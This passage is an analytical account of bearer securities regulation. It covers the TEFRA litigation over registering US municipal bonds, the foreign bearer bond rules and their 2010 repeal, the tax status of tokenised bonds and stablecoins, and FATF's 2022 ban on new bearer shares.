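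The effects of credit rating and maturity in the equations differed significantly between the two periods, which suggested that changes like this had happened. Puglisi proposed that including the market interest rate might correct for this, but he could not explain how it would correct for changes in the effect of other factors, such as credit rating. The market rate after July 1983 would also already include any penalty for registration.

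The experts needed either bearer bonds issued after the deadline, which did not exist, or a comparable group of bonds whose form had stayed the same throughout. Without one of these, adding thousands more issues from the same two periods would not have helped. The few municipal bonds registered before TEFRA were a poor comparison group because the market had treated them as oddities.

Roberts concluded that the experts were trying to measure "a very small and perhaps ephemeral effect" with methods that were too imprecise. The studies did not settle whether registration had raised interest rates, and he held that the states had failed to prove the increase of 5 to 15 basis points they claimed. Based on the traders' evidence, a temporary penalty in 1983 seems likely, and a penalty of a few basis points in 1986 is possible.

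He added that the states should lose even if their figures were right. If investors did accept less interest on bearer bonds, he thought it was as likely as not because some of them wanted to evade tax or hide the proceeds of crime. In his view, Congress was entitled to take away any savings the states made from such investors.

The gap could have been small even if many people were using bearer bonds to evade tax. According to Fried and colleagues, individuals directly held only about 10 to 12 per cent of municipal bonds. If prices depended mainly on institutions that did not care about anonymity, evaders could have got it for almost nothing extra.

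### Three cases from New Jersey

Nobody at the trial could say how much tax people had evaded with municipal bearer bonds. The State of South Carolina (1987) told the Supreme Court that John Chapoton, the Treasury official who had urged Congress to require registration, admitted he had only anecdotes to support his reasons. The Treasury gave the governors' lawyers a confidential IRS investigation into the use of bearer bonds to hide income, but the investigation never became part of the trial record.

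Instead, the Treasury relied on three criminal cases:

- In *United States v. J.B. Hanauer & Co.* (1984), the IRS discovered that one office of a New Jersey bond firm had bought more than $12 million of municipal bearer bonds with customers' cash. Most of the cash was unreported taxable income.
- *United States v. Cornelius Gallagher* (1972) ended in the conviction of a US congressman who had concealed more than $300,000 of taxable income in municipal bearer bonds.
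- In *United States v. Genser* (1978), several businessmen had hidden more than $2 million of income through some 100 bond transactions over five years.

The three cases show that people did use the bonds in this way, and for large sums, but they are little evidence of how common it was. Together they involved a little over $14 million, while the IRS estimated that $87.2 billion of legal income went unreported in 1981 alone. All three came from New Jersey because the Treasury's witnesses had worked there, and Roberts had no evidence on whether the state was typical. Investigators had also solved all three, so they would not include the people best at hiding money in bearer bonds.

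Roberts therefore found no figures for evasion of estate, gift or capital gains tax through municipal bearer bonds, or for income concealed in them. He still thought Congress had acted reasonably, because the bonds were useful to tax evaders. They were easy to carry and hide, could absorb large amounts of cash, and were easy to sell at published prices. They also paid interest that nobody had to report to the IRS, because it was tax-exempt.

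The National Governors' Association (1987) later overstated the evidence, writing in a reply brief that Congress's own revenue figures showed no gain from registration. On the page the brief cited, Roberts had written only that the record contained no figures for evasion. The lack of figures weakens any claim that registration raised a particular amount of tax, but it is not evidence that registration raised none.

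### Could evaders get around the register?

The states also argued that registration would not stop evasion even if bearer bonds had encouraged it. They pointed out that brokers already reported sales of both bearer and registered bonds, while transfer agents reported to the IRS only when an issuer paid off a bond. Owners of either kind could avoid a report by selling without a broker.

Roberts replied that this was much harder with a registered bond, because the seller needed a guaranteed signature and the transfer agent needed detailed information about the owner. He also accepted officials' evidence that the IRS could make transfer agents report transfers. The National Governors' Association disputed this, arguing that the law covered only brokers and other middlemen, and that a transfer agent does not know a bond's price or even whether the owner sold it or gave it away.

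Another difficulty in judging the effect on capital gains tax is that TEFRA also expanded brokers' duty to report sales. Even if people had declared more of their gains after 1983, it would have been hard to tell whether the registers or the brokers' reports were the cause.

The states next objected that a determined evader could hide money in registered bonds too. Roberts's main reply was that this would take at least one more crime. Someone who puts undeclared cash into a bearer bond leaves no record of ownership. With a registered bond, the same person must also falsify the record, perhaps by using an invented name or persuading someone else to lie. Roberts thought most people with income to hide would prefer an asset that did not require this.

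That seems right for a casual evader, but it is less clear for an organised scheme such as the one at Hanauer. The states noted that dishonest brokers there were already breaking several laws, including the rules on reporting cash transactions. Such brokers might also have been willing to enter false names.

The reply is even weaker against nominees, because using one is legal. An evader who used a nominee would break the law by not declaring the income, but would not have to falsify the register. Roberts accepted this as an imperfection and answered only that investigators would still have more information than bearer bonds gave them. How much more would depend on whether the nominee had kept records and would hand them over.

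The states also predicted that evaders would switch to other assets that were easy to move and sell without a report, such as gold, antiques, stamps and coins. Roberts replied that few of these had all the advantages of a municipal bearer bond and that none paid interest. A person with $100,000 in tax-exempt bonds at 6 per cent gets $6,000 a year. The same amount in gold pays nothing, and the owner gains only if its price rises. Losing the interest would make evasion less attractive, and some people might give it up. But Roberts had no evidence of how many would, and people who mainly wanted to hide money might not mind the loss.

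At the time of the trial, evaders could still buy old bearer bonds, which were a better substitute than gold. Leonard and Meyer had found some on dealers' lists as late as August 1985. While these bonds were still on sale, even perfect figures would have shown little about the rule's eventual effect.

The last objection was that the registers were hard to use. To find the right transfer agent, an investigator had to know both whom to investigate and which bonds that person owned, and there were some 47,000 issuers. Investigators could use a register to help confirm a suspicion, but were unlikely to find new suspects that way.

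Roberts agreed that this limited the records' value, but explained how they could help once an investigation had begun. When the IRS cannot find the source of someone's income, it can compare the person's total wealth at the beginning and end of a tax year. Suppose a shopkeeper reports an income of $40,000 and turns out to own $200,000 of bonds. If the shopkeeper bought them that year, the money probably came from undeclared income. If they had been in a safe for fifteen years, they prove nothing about that year. With bearer bonds, the IRS may have no way to find out which is true, but a register shows when the bonds changed hands. (The date can be wrong if the buyer delays telling the transfer agent.)

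The National Governors' Association objected that when tax investigators found bearer bonds, they could generally tell who possessed them. But in the shopkeeper's case, the IRS would already know who possessed the bonds and would need to find out when the shopkeeper had acquired them.

Registers also helped with other taxes. They could reveal bonds missing from an estate tax return and help the IRS work out what a seller had originally paid for a bond, and so the taxable gain. If a municipality broke the conditions for tax exemption, making the interest on its bonds taxable, the IRS could use the register to find who owed the tax. Roberts had no evidence of how often this last situation arose or how much tax the IRS had recovered.

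In its reply brief, the National Governors' Association argued that Congress had better options: it could require every transfer to go through a broker, or require all bonds to be kept in a central depository such as DTC. Either rule would have addressed a weakness of registration, the private handover of signed certificates. Either would also have shifted much of the work from the association's own members to brokers or depositories.

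The market was already moving towards depositories. Michigan's treasurer, Robert Bowman, testified that municipal bonds would probably have ended up in a registered book-entry system even without TEFRA. South Carolina disputed this. If Bowman was right, TEFRA only brought the change forward, and states would eventually have faced some of the same costs.

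## How were bearer bonds sold abroad treated after 1982?

TEFRA let American companies keep selling bearer bonds to foreigners. By 1982 both the federal government and large companies relied on foreign lenders. They raised this money in the Euromarkets, the international markets for bonds sold outside the borrower's home country, where bearer form was normal. As *Bearer or Registered?* explains, many foreign investors would put their money elsewhere if a borrower asked who they were. Bond contracts often required the company to repay the bonds early if a change in the law forced holders to identify themselves, unless holders could stay anonymous by paying a tax and the company chose to cover it.

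The exemption protected only American tax revenue. TEFRA imposed no penalty if a German investor used an American company's bearer bond to hide money from the German tax office.

### Keeping the bonds away from Americans

An issuer of bearer bonds escaped the penalties if it met three conditions:

- it had arrangements reasonably designed to ensure that only non-Americans bought the bonds in the original sale;
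- it paid interest only outside the United States;
- it printed a warning to American holders on the face of each bond.

The Treasury's standard warning began, "Any United States person who holds this obligation will be subject to limitations". It then cited the two tax provisions that deny holders a deduction for losses and the lower tax on capital gains.

For the first condition, the Treasury wrote two sets of selling rules, known as the C rules and the D rules after the paragraphs in which they appear. (Older A and B rules cover bonds issued before 7 September 1990.)

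The C rules suit a sale with no American involvement, such as a French company selling bonds in Paris to French investors. The company must issue the bonds outside the United States, and nobody selling them may deal with a buyer while either party is in the United States, though some preparatory work there is allowed. These bonds do not need the warning, so a foreign company can comply without knowing about TEFRA. But a single telephone call to a prospective buyer in New York can trigger the excise tax. American companies could hardly use the C rules, except for some sales through the overseas branches of banks.

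Any issuer can use the D rules, which require more paperwork but allow for mistakes. The issuer and its underwriters agree not to offer or sell the bonds to Americans, and nobody may deliver the paper bonds in the United States. If an underwriter's employee breaks the agreement, the issuer still owes no excise tax, provided the underwriter had procedures that should have prevented the breach.

The D rules also require a declaration about each owner before the issuer pays the first interest or hands over a paper bond. If a Swiss investor buys through a bank in Zurich, for example, the bank tells Euroclear, a clearing organisation much like DTC, that its customer is not American. Euroclear then passes a declaration to the issuer without naming the investor. The issuer learns that the owner is not American, which is the only fact about the owner that matters for American tax.

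The declaration covers only the first owner. The Swiss investor could later sell the bond to an American, who would face the penalties on holders. These would discourage an American who declared the bond, but not one who hid it and never meant to report a gain or loss.

Americans could also hold the bonds without penalty through a bank or broker that reported the interest and sale proceeds to the IRS. The D rules allowed sales to such institutions but not offers. *Bearer or Registered?* suggests that the institution would therefore have to learn of the bonds without being offered them and make the first approach.

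A foreign issuer could owe the excise tax just because an underwriter had marketed its bonds in the United States. Even the World Bank, which treaties exempt from American tax, obtained an IRS ruling that it complied with the selling rules. Such bodies had a practical reason to comply, because their paying agents might not be exempt and could avoid reporting payments or withholding tax if the issuer had followed the rules.

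### Why registered bonds needed more forms

The United States required American borrowers to deduct a 30 per cent withholding tax from the interest they paid to foreign lenders. The tax raised little, because lenders could choose borrowers in countries without such a tax.

American companies avoided the withholding tax by borrowing through subsidiaries in the Netherlands Antilles. The subsidiary sold the bonds and lent the money to its parent, and a tax treaty exempted the interest that the parent paid. On a $100 million loan at 12 per cent, the withholding tax would have been $3.6 million a year. The subsidiary typically kept a margin of at least 1 per cent, or $1 million. Antilles tax on that margin was at most $300,000, and special rulings could reduce it. The IRS disliked the arrangement, but without it American companies would have been shut out of the bearer bond markets abroad.

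In 1984 Congress abolished the withholding tax on most interest paid to foreign bondholders, which it called portfolio interest. The holder of a registered bond had to provide a Form W-8 giving their identity and stating that they were not American. For a bearer bond, the issuer only had to follow the foreign selling rules.

An American company selling bonds in London therefore had to collect tax forms from holders of registered bonds but not from holders of bearer bonds. Each rule made some sense by itself, since buyers who wanted anonymity would have no use for a bearer bond if the issuer demanded their names. Together, the rules gave American companies a reason to prefer bearer bonds, which TEFRA was meant to discourage.

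The rules were even less consistent for short-term debt. TEFRA's penalties did not apply to bonds lasting a year or less. But if a bearer bond lasted more than 183 days, its interest was exempt from the withholding tax only if the issuer followed TEFRA's selling rules, including the printed warning. An American company that wanted the exemption for a nine-month bearer bond therefore had to print a warning about penalties that did not apply.

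### What Congress repealed in 2010

The Hiring Incentives to Restore Employment Act (HIRE Act), passed in March 2010, ended most of the special treatment for bearer bonds sold to foreigners. This change applied to bonds issued after 18 March 2012, so issuers had two years to prepare. The IRS's *Guidance Regarding the Repeal of Section 163(f)(2)(B)* (Notice 2012-20, published in 2012) explained which rules had changed.

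| Treatment of a bearer bond sold under the foreign selling rules | Issued by 18 March 2012 | Issued later |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer can deduct the interest from US taxable profit | Yes | No |
| Interest from a US borrower can escape the 30% withholding tax | Yes | No |
| Issuer owes the excise tax | No | No |
| American holder can usually deduct losses and treat gains as capital gains | No | No |

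Suppose an American company borrowed $100 million from foreign investors in 2013 at 5 per cent. If it issued registered bonds, it would pay $5 million a year in interest and save $1.75 million in tax at the 35 per cent corporate rate of the time, for a net cost of $3.25 million.

With bearer bonds, the IRS would take 30 per cent of the interest. If the contract made the company cover that tax, the company would have to pay $7.14 million for investors to receive $5 million, and could deduct none of it. The cost would be more than twice as high, even without any excise tax. Few American companies would have had a reason to pay that much.

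Mondaq's *Repeal of Bearer Bond Exception Effective March 19 2012* explains that foreign companies might not need an American tax deduction, and that the withholding tax did not apply to the interest they paid because it did not come from an American source. The excise tax remained, but Congress had kept the exception for bonds sold to foreigners. A German company that follows the selling rules therefore loses nothing under American law by selling bearer bonds to Germans. The IRS confirmed in 2012 that the C and D rules would continue to apply for this purpose.

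Without the exception, the German company could, at least on paper, have owed American excise tax on bonds that no American had bought. But the exception also means that the HIRE Act left foreign bearer bonds to other countries' laws. Congress does not seem to have changed this since. CustomsMobile publishes amendment notes with the tax code, running to 2025, and the last change they list to the subsection on registered bonds was made by the HIRE Act.

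### What counts as registered when nobody handles paper?

After 2012, an American issuer's tax bill depended even more on whether a bond was registered, but registration had become harder to determine. In many countries bonds moved only between accounts at a clearing organisation. Some had no certificate, while others had a certificate marked "bearer" that stayed in a vault.

The old regulations caused trouble for both kinds because they treated a bond as bearer if its holder could ever convert it into bearer form, and many paperless systems promised investors paper certificates if the system shut down. Japan's securities depository asked the IRS about this. In Notice 2006-99, the IRS (2006) described an unnamed country whose law required bonds to be held in a paperless system. Investors there could get bearer certificates only if the clearing organisation closed without a successor.

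The IRS decided that such bonds were registered. It reasoned that a closure would be an extraordinary event, unlike a holder's right to request a bearer certificate in the ordinary course of business. Because the ruling could have disrupted arrangements for bonds that companies had already sold as bearer bonds, the IRS allowed bonds issued before 2007 under the D rules to keep their bearer treatment until they matured, so some bonds could count as bearer for tax purposes even though no certificate existed.

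The HIRE Act wrote paperless systems into the statute, but this raised doubts about bonds that did have a certificate. Notice 2012-20 dealt with them. Suppose a company prints a single bearer certificate for a $500 million issue and deposits it with a clearing organisation. The IRS treats the bond as registered if the certificate is "effectively immobilized", which requires two things:

- the clearing organisation holds the certificate for the investors and may transfer it only to a successor that holds it on the same terms;
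- investors can transfer their interests only through the clearing organisation's accounts.

A bond whose certificate stays with a clearing organisation counts as registered even if the certificate says "bearer", because nobody can sell the bond by handing it over. The IRS allowed investors to receive bearer certificates in three cases: the clearing organisation closes without a successor, the issuer defaults, or the issuer asks for certificates because a change in tax law would otherwise hurt it. Once holders have the right to a bearer certificate, the bond no longer counts as registered, even if none of them asks for one.

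In 2017 the Treasury and the IRS proposed to put most of this into regulations. The IRS's *Guidance on the Definition of Registered Form* (2017) would remove default from the list of permitted events. Investors may need certificates to sue an issuer that has defaulted, but according to the proposal those certificates could be registered. The older regulations were still in use several years later. In the IRS's *Interests Will Be Considered Obligations in Registered Form* (2022), a private ruling dated December 2021, a taxpayer asked for a decision under wording the proposal would have replaced.

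This approach sensibly looks at how a bond can change hands rather than what is printed on it. But it does not guarantee that anyone can trace the investor, who may still hold the bond through a series of nominees.

For bonds from American borrowers, Form W-8 fills part of this gap. Since the HIRE Act, foreign investors have generally needed someone to vouch that they are not American to avoid the withholding tax. An ordinary bank vouching for its customers must attach a form from each beneficial owner. But a qualified intermediary, a foreign institution with its own agreement with the IRS, can give a statement about its customers instead, so their names may stay with the intermediary. The HIRE Act probably made owners more traceable mainly by extending these checks, since many bearer certificates were already locked in vaults.

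### Bonds recorded on a blockchain

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, with no single one in charge. A tokenised bond is one whose ownership, or a copy of the ownership record, takes the form of a token on such a ledger. As of mid-2026, neither the Treasury nor the IRS appears to have published a ruling on whether a tokenised bond counts as registered.

Under the existing test, a tokenized bond should count as registered if a transfer agent keeps the company's official list of owners and a token transfer has no legal effect until the agent records the new owner. In that case, the blockchain is only a way of sending instructions to the agent. The 2017 proposal would accept an "electronic or physical register", so using a blockchain should not by itself be an obstacle.

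Now suppose the company promises to pay whoever controls the token, and anyone can transfer it to any address. In economic terms, the token would work much like a bearer certificate, and it would be difficult to treat as registered for two reasons. The issuer, its agent or a clearing organisation is supposed to keep the register, and a public blockchain may belong to none of them. A book entry also has to identify the owner, and a blockchain address need not be linked to a name. The issuer could argue that it had adopted the blockchain as its register, but it would still have trouble showing that the entries identified the owners.

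Many designs fall between these two. For example, a company might allow transfers only between addresses whose owners it has checked, but keep the power to lift the restriction later. Under the rule on conversion, this power might make the bond fail the test from the first day.

*"RWAs" Onchain*, by the pseudonymous tax writer cryptotaxguy.eth, argues that tokenised debt generally needs records of its beneficial owners outside the blockchain to avoid the bearer bond penalties. This is cautious advice for an American issuer, which also has to deal with the withholding tax. It may go further than the definition of registered form requires, since bonds in a nominee's name have always qualified. The paper adds that these checks and limits on transfer remove many of the benefits of using a blockchain.

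Bank regulators have been quicker to say how their rules treat tokenised securities. Bloomberg Tax's *Fed Says Tokenized Securities Get Same Capital Treatment* (2026) reports that in March 2026 three American agencies said banks should generally hold as much capital against an eligible tokenised security as against the ordinary version. They called the capital rule "technology neutral". It does not settle the tax question, which depends on who keeps the record and whom it identifies.

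The government has discussed the bearer bond rules more directly for stablecoins, which are tokens that the issuer promises to redeem for a fixed sum, usually a dollar. In a report on digital assets, the White House (2025) wrote that stablecoins "function somewhat like bearer bonds", because they are easy to trade and holding them does not identify the owner. It also considered debt the most appropriate tax category for them.

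If stablecoins are debt, TEFRA's penalties might apply, including the excise tax on American issuers. The White House thought these penalties would make stablecoins impractical. It asked Congress to address the bearer bond rules as a possible obstacle to the widespread use of stablecoins, and did not recommend requiring issuers to register holders. If Congress did not act, it wanted the Treasury and the IRS to consider guidance, perhaps concluding that stablecoins do not have to be registered. They could possibly rely on the exception for debt that matures within a year, since holders can redeem many stablecoins on demand.

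In 1982 Congress treated easy transfer and anonymity as reasons to penalise bearer bonds. The White House recognised that stablecoins have the same features but gave more weight to their use in payments.

Congress was considering several bills on digital assets in 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Digital Asset PARITY Act* (2026), introduced in May, has a section on stablecoins that would let most holders ignore small gains and losses, but it does not deal with the bearer bond rules. In June the Joint Committee on Taxation (2026) listed the provisions of six other bills and a discussion draft. These covered matters such as network fees, donations and lending, but not registered form.

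### The bearer debt that remains

Most bearer bonds sold in the United States before TEFRA's deadlines have matured, since even the thirty-year ones fell due by 2013. Holders have little reason to keep a matured bond, because it normally stops earning interest. Some certificates may still be in safes, though, and others may be lost. An issuer knows how much it has not yet repaid, but it may not know who has the certificates or whether they still exist.

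The bearer bonds that American companies sold abroad will take longer to disappear, because those issued by 18 March 2012 keep their old tax treatment. A thirty-year bond issued that day can remain a bearer bond until March 2042.

Foreign companies can still issue bearer bonds where their own law allows it, so there is no date by which the last one will mature. Any count of them would depend on the definition used, because a bond with a single bearer certificate locked in a clearing system may be a bearer bond under the law of the country where the company issued it but a registered bond for American tax purposes.

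## Why did FATF turn against bearer shares?

The authorities may not know who controls a company that has issued bearer shares, just as they may not know who is owed money on a bearer bond. But a company can open bank accounts, own ships and buy houses in its own name, and whoever holds most of its shares can normally choose the directors and so decide what happens to everything it owns.

The holder of a bearer bond has to collect from an issuer that is usually a stranger, through a paying agent that can refuse. In a small private company, the holder of the bearer shares chooses the people who run it, so there may be no independent party to refuse payment. A share also has no maturity date, and its holder need not wait for a dividend, because the company can pay the holder a salary or lend them money or a house.

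A share certificate can also be worth far more than a bond certificate. Someone hiding $1 million would need 200 of the $5,000 municipal bonds described earlier, but a single share certificate can represent ownership of a whole company, however much the company owns.

### Who owns the ship?

In July 2002 a committee of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, ordered a study of how shipowners hide their identities. Governments feared that terrorists might use ships to carry weapons or earn money. The OECD's *Ownership and Control of Ships* (2003) described bearer shares as "perhaps the single most important" way for an owner to stay anonymous.

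Shipowners' anonymity came mainly from companies rather than from ship registries. Most registries asked who owned a vessel, but the owner could be a company registered in a country that did not ask who owned the company. Some ship registries also advertised secrecy. An advertisement for Anguilla's registry listed the availability of bearer shares and a promise not to disclose beneficial owners as its two main attractions.

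Suppose a smuggler wants a cargo ship. A formation agent sets up a company with one bearer share and makes one of its own employees the director. The company buys the ship and opens a bank account. The ship register lists the company, the company register lists the director, and the smuggler keeps the share certificate. If the police investigate, the smuggler can hand the certificate to a cousin, who then owns the company. The ship still belongs to the company and the director is the same, so neither register changes. Even if the bank correctly identified the smuggler when it opened the account, its records are now wrong.

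The police could still ask a court to detain the ship or block the account, so the company's assets can be frozen even though its owner cannot be traced. But an authority that wants to freeze everything a particular person owns, for example under sanctions, first has to find out which companies belong to that person.

The OECD's ranking of bearer shares was a judgement based on comparing countries' rules, not on counting ships. The study also listed nominee shareholders, nominee directors and professional agents among the common and effective ways to hide ownership, and found that owners who wanted secrecy usually combined several methods. Some countries could not force a nominee to name the real owner. The smuggler could therefore have hidden ownership without a bearer share, although a nominee would have known the smuggler's identity and could have revealed it.

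Other studies support the general worry about anonymous companies. *Behind the Corporate Veil* (OECD, 2001) found that criminals most often misused the kinds of company and trust that offered the most anonymity, according to a description reproduced by the U.S. Tax Court. A decade later, researchers for the World Bank and the United Nations examined more than 150 cases of large-scale corruption. In most of them, someone had used at least one company or similar entity to conceal the owner.

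*Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (July 2018) drew on more than 100 case studies. It was a joint report by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, and the Egmont Group, a network of national agencies that analyse suspicious payments. The Caribbean Financial Action Task Force (CFATF), one of FATF's regional partners, later summarised the report as finding that bearer shares were one of several ways to misuse a company for money laundering (*Revision to Recommendation 24, Part V*, 2024). Like the three New Jersey bond cases, these case studies include only schemes that somebody discovered, so they are weak evidence of how often criminals need bearer shares.

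### From a general duty to a ban

FATF adopted its first rule on bearer shares in June 2003, when it revised its Recommendations, the standards it expects every country to meet. A country whose companies could issue bearer shares had to take appropriate measures to keep money launderers from misusing them and be able to show that the measures were adequate, but FATF did not specify what the measures should be.

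In the next full revision, FATF (2012) moved the rule to Recommendation 24, which deals with the ownership of companies and other legal persons. It added bearer share warrants, documents that entitle whoever holds them to shares in a company. An official note to the recommendation suggested four measures, any one of which could be enough:

- prohibit bearer shares and warrants;
- convert them into registered form;
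- immobilise them with a regulated financial institution or professional intermediary;
- make shareholders with a controlling interest identify themselves to the company, and make the company record their names.

The last option was by far the weakest because it depended on the holder coming forward and did not apply to smaller shareholders. If a country treated anything above 25 per cent as a controlling interest, someone who held every share could give certificates for 20 per cent to each of five relatives, and none of them would have to tell the company. Even an accurate notification could go out of date as soon as the certificate changed hands.

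The choice of measures did not work well. In a paper on best practice, FATF reported that countries had failed to reduce the risks from bearer shares, mainly because the authorities could not easily find out who owned them. JD Supra's summary adds that countries generally lacked effective penalties for companies that gave wrong or outdated information about their owners.

FATF proposed a ban on new bearer shares in its draft revision of Recommendation 24, which it opened to public consultation (FATF, 2021), and adopted the ban on 4 March 2022. FATF's *Public Statement on revisions to R.24* (2022) gave as reasons the "significant misuse" of companies and the poor results of FATF's own country assessments. Countries must now prohibit new bearer shares and bearer share warrants, and have existing ones converted into registered form or immobilised.

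Notifying the company is still an option, but only as a temporary measure. Until a share has been converted or immobilised, its holder must identify themselves to the company before using any of the share's rights, such as voting or receiving a dividend. This now applies to every holder, however small the stake.

CFATF describes the change as an end to "grandfathering", which let existing bearer shares continue under the old rules. A share lasts as long as the company does, so exempting existing bearer shares could have kept them in use indefinitely, whereas old American bearer bonds would all eventually mature.

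The rule requires countries to act within a reasonable time. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (2023) suggests about two years and notes that France and Switzerland each gave holders 18 months. A holder who has not acted by the deadline must lose some or all shareholder rights. The guidance also mentions cancelling the shares as a last step.

### What counts as a bearer share?

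Under FATF's definition, a bearer share gives ownership of a company to whoever possesses a physical certificate, and nobody can trace the owner. The definition also includes "any other similar instruments without traceability", so a company cannot escape it just by giving the certificate another name.

FATF defines a bearer share warrant in the same way, but investors often use "warrant" to mean a right to buy new shares, such as 1,000 shares at $2 each. FATF does not count that right as a bearer share warrant, because the investor owns no part of the company until they use it and pay for the shares. FATF does count a document that already entitles its holder to 1,000 existing shares, if the owner is untraceable.

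A share can also be called a bearer share in national law without being one for FATF. The guidance gives three main variants:

- **Paperless bearer shares.** In France, a "bearer" share is an entry in an account at an authorised intermediary, while a "registered" share is an entry in the company's own books. The intermediary knows the account holder in the first case and the company does in the second.
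- **Certificates that never leave a depository.** Investors have no right to a certificate of their own, and the company can ask the intermediaries, one after another, who holds the shares.
- **Certificates behind depositary receipts.** Some countries allow paper certificates only for shares that investors will hold entirely abroad, through receipts that represent them. A central depository keeps the certificates and can trace them.

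The American tax rule on immobilised bonds mainly concerns how they can change hands, but FATF also wants the authorities to be able to find the owner. Under the French system, the account may be in a nominee's name, so finding the owner may take another step. The 2022 revision also tightened the rules on nominees. A country must prohibit nominee arrangements, license nominees, or require them to disclose whom they act for.

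The largest exception is for companies listed on a stock exchange. They may keep existing bearer shares and issue new ones if disclosure rules make their beneficial owners adequately transparent. The argument for the exception is that a listed company already has to publish its major shareholders, and it would be hard for one person to hide control of it.

The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, replied to FATF's consultation that stock exchange rules usually exist to protect investors rather than to catch money launderers. Some of these rules exempt large shareholders who do not intend to vote. The group also pointed out that a holding of 0.01 per cent can be worth millions of dollars. In a company valued at $50 billion, it would be worth $5 million. Nobody could control the company with that stake, but it would be a good place to keep stolen money. The exception therefore makes more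 sense if the aim is to find who controls companies than if it is to find hidden wealth.

### How can FATF change a country's law?

Ministers of the member jurisdictions set up FATF in 1989. It works mainly through mutual evaluations and cannot pass laws or fine a government. In an evaluation, officials from other countries, or from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, report on a country's laws and how well those laws work. FATF's members discuss and adopt the report, and FATF then publishes it.

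FATF rates each country on whether it has the required laws, from non-compliant to compliant, and separately on whether those laws work. By early 2023 fewer than half of all countries were compliant or largely compliant with Recommendation 24. Only 9 per cent were effective enough at preventing the misuse of companies, the lowest share for any outcome FATF assesses. Both figures cover all of the recommendation's requirements, not just the rules on bearer shares.

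A country with poor ratings has to keep reporting on its progress and can ask for higher ratings when it changes its law. Burkina Faso, for example, improved its rating on Recommendation 24 this way. AMLP Forum's *FATF recognises Burkina Faso’s progress in upgrading Recommendation 8* reports that the country was by then compliant or largely compliant with 32 of the 40 Recommendations. It still had to report on the other eight.

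FATF can also put a country with serious failings on a public list. In 2003 Luxembourg's financial regulator sent local firms an updated list (CSSF, 2003). FATF had removed St Vincent and the Grenadines because the country had improved its laws and regulation, which left nine countries, including Egypt, Nigeria and the Philippines. The regulator reminded firms to be especially careful with clients and payments from those nine.

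Such a warning can make ordinary business more expensive for a whole country. An honest exporter in Manila might wait longer for a payment or lose an account in Luxembourg, and so have a reason to press the Philippine government to comply. But FATF lists countries for serious weaknesses across their anti-money-laundering systems, so a country whose only fault was its law on bearer shares was unlikely to be listed.

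The OECD put pressure on countries through tax. In April 2009, after several tax scandals and a financial crisis that had drained public revenue, the G20 leaders declared that the era of banking secrecy was over and said they were ready to use sanctions. That September, governments reorganised the Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, which had begun in 2000 as a smaller group of OECD members and financial centres. It grew from 89 members to 158 over the next ten years.

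Members of the Global Forum review one another to see whether they can answer foreign tax authorities' requests for information. Members received more than 250,000 such requests in the Forum's first ten years. Suppose the German tax office thinks a dentist in Munich owns a company on a Caribbean island, and asks the island's tax office to check. If the company has bearer shares and nobody keeps a record of the holders, the island's tax office cannot answer, even if it is willing to. The reviewers treat this as a failing in the island's law.

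The Forum's ten-year report, OECD's *Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes*, counted over 40 jurisdictions that had abolished bearer shares since 2009 or made adequate arrangements to identify their owners. About 90 per cent of the members it had reviewed had done one or the other. The report counts the two together, so neither figure gives the number that chose abolition.

Many of these countries were also facing FATF evaluations, so the Forum was not solely responsible. But the timing suggests that its reviews, and the threat of sanctions behind them, contributed. All these countries acted while FATF still let them choose among several measures, so when FATF required a ban on new bearer shares in 2022, it was partly catching up with what many countries had already done.

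### The first results under the new rule

FATF gave countries time to change their laws before grading them on the 2022 rule. FATF (2023), a paper on assessment methods, explains that the rule would apply only from the fifth round of evaluations, and that the remaining fourth-round evaluations would use the old method. A good fourth-round rating may therefore mean only that a country had chosen one of the 2012 options.

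Malaysia was among the first countries assessed in the fifth round. Its rating on Recommendation 24 rose from partially compliant to largely compliant in 2025, after it amended its Companies Act and issued new guidance on reporting beneficial owners. According to FinTech Global's *Malaysia’s AML reforms under the FATF spotlight in 2025*, FATF thought some changes were too recent for it to judge how well they worked.

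FATF adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore in February 2026 (FATF, 2026) and on Canada and Türkiye in June (FATF, 2026). Countries evaluated in this round also get a list of the most important improvements to make and deadlines for them. This should make delay harder to excuse, though FATF still depends on follow-up reports and public criticism to enforce the deadlines.

MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's body for evaluating measures against money laundering, covers 33 jurisdictions. Its annual report for 2024 found that members had done well on making beneficial owners transparent (Wahl, 2025, *MONEYVAL*). But the evaluations behind that finding came too early to be much of a test of the 2022 rule.

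Even a fifth-round rating on Recommendation 24 doesn't measure the treatment of bearer shares alone, because the recommendation also covers company registers, nominees, foreign companies, penalties and cooperation between countries. A country could abolish bearer shares and still get a poor rating because its company register was full of errors.

### Should a bank or lawyer be allowed to keep the old shares?

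The 2022 revision moved countries towards central registers of beneficial owners, but it did not require one for holders of immobilised bearer shares. A bank or a supervised professional, such as a lawyer, can keep the certificates and the owners' names, and give the names to the authorities on request.

The Tax Justice Network argued that this made little sense. FATF had revised the recommendation because relying on companies and intermediaries for information about owners was not enough, yet it was now relying on intermediaries for the riskiest shares. The group said FATF was "endorsing secrecy for pre-existing bearer shares". It wanted holders to have between six months and a year to convert their shares or register them with a government authority, after which any shares not converted or registered would become worthless.

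The group also objected to using Switzerland as a model. It said Swiss law gave holders five years to comply and another ten, until 2034, to claim compensation. FATF's guidance mentions only the automatic conversion after 18 months. The two accounts seem to describe different deadlines, one for converting the shares and the other for their owners to come forward. FATF kept both the Swiss example and the option of using an intermediary in its final guidance.

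Open Ownership, an organisation that helps governments set up ownership registers, was more positive about the revision. Its *FATF recommendation 24*, based on the public statement and the consultation draft, welcomed the ban on new bearer shares but complained that FATF did not explicitly require countries to capture existing ones. The adopted rule requires existing shares to be converted or immobilised, but it doesn't require the owner's name to go into a central register, so part of the complaint still applies.

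How much this matters depends on what an investigator already knows. If the police want to know who owns a particular company, they can ask which bank has the certificates, and the bank can give them the name. If they want to know which companies a particular person owns, they could search a central register for the person's name. Without a register, they would have to ask every bank and law firm that might have certificates, and some of those might warn the client.

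The gap is smaller than the critics suggest, because a company with immobilised shares still has to follow the rest of Recommendation 24. It must identify its beneficial owners, and the country must keep that information in a register or have an equally efficient alternative. Someone who owns 60 per cent through certificates at a bank should therefore appear in those records. Someone who owns 10 per cent might not, since countries can set the threshold for beneficial ownership as high as 25 per cent. The majority owner could also be missing if the country uses a poor alternative to a register.

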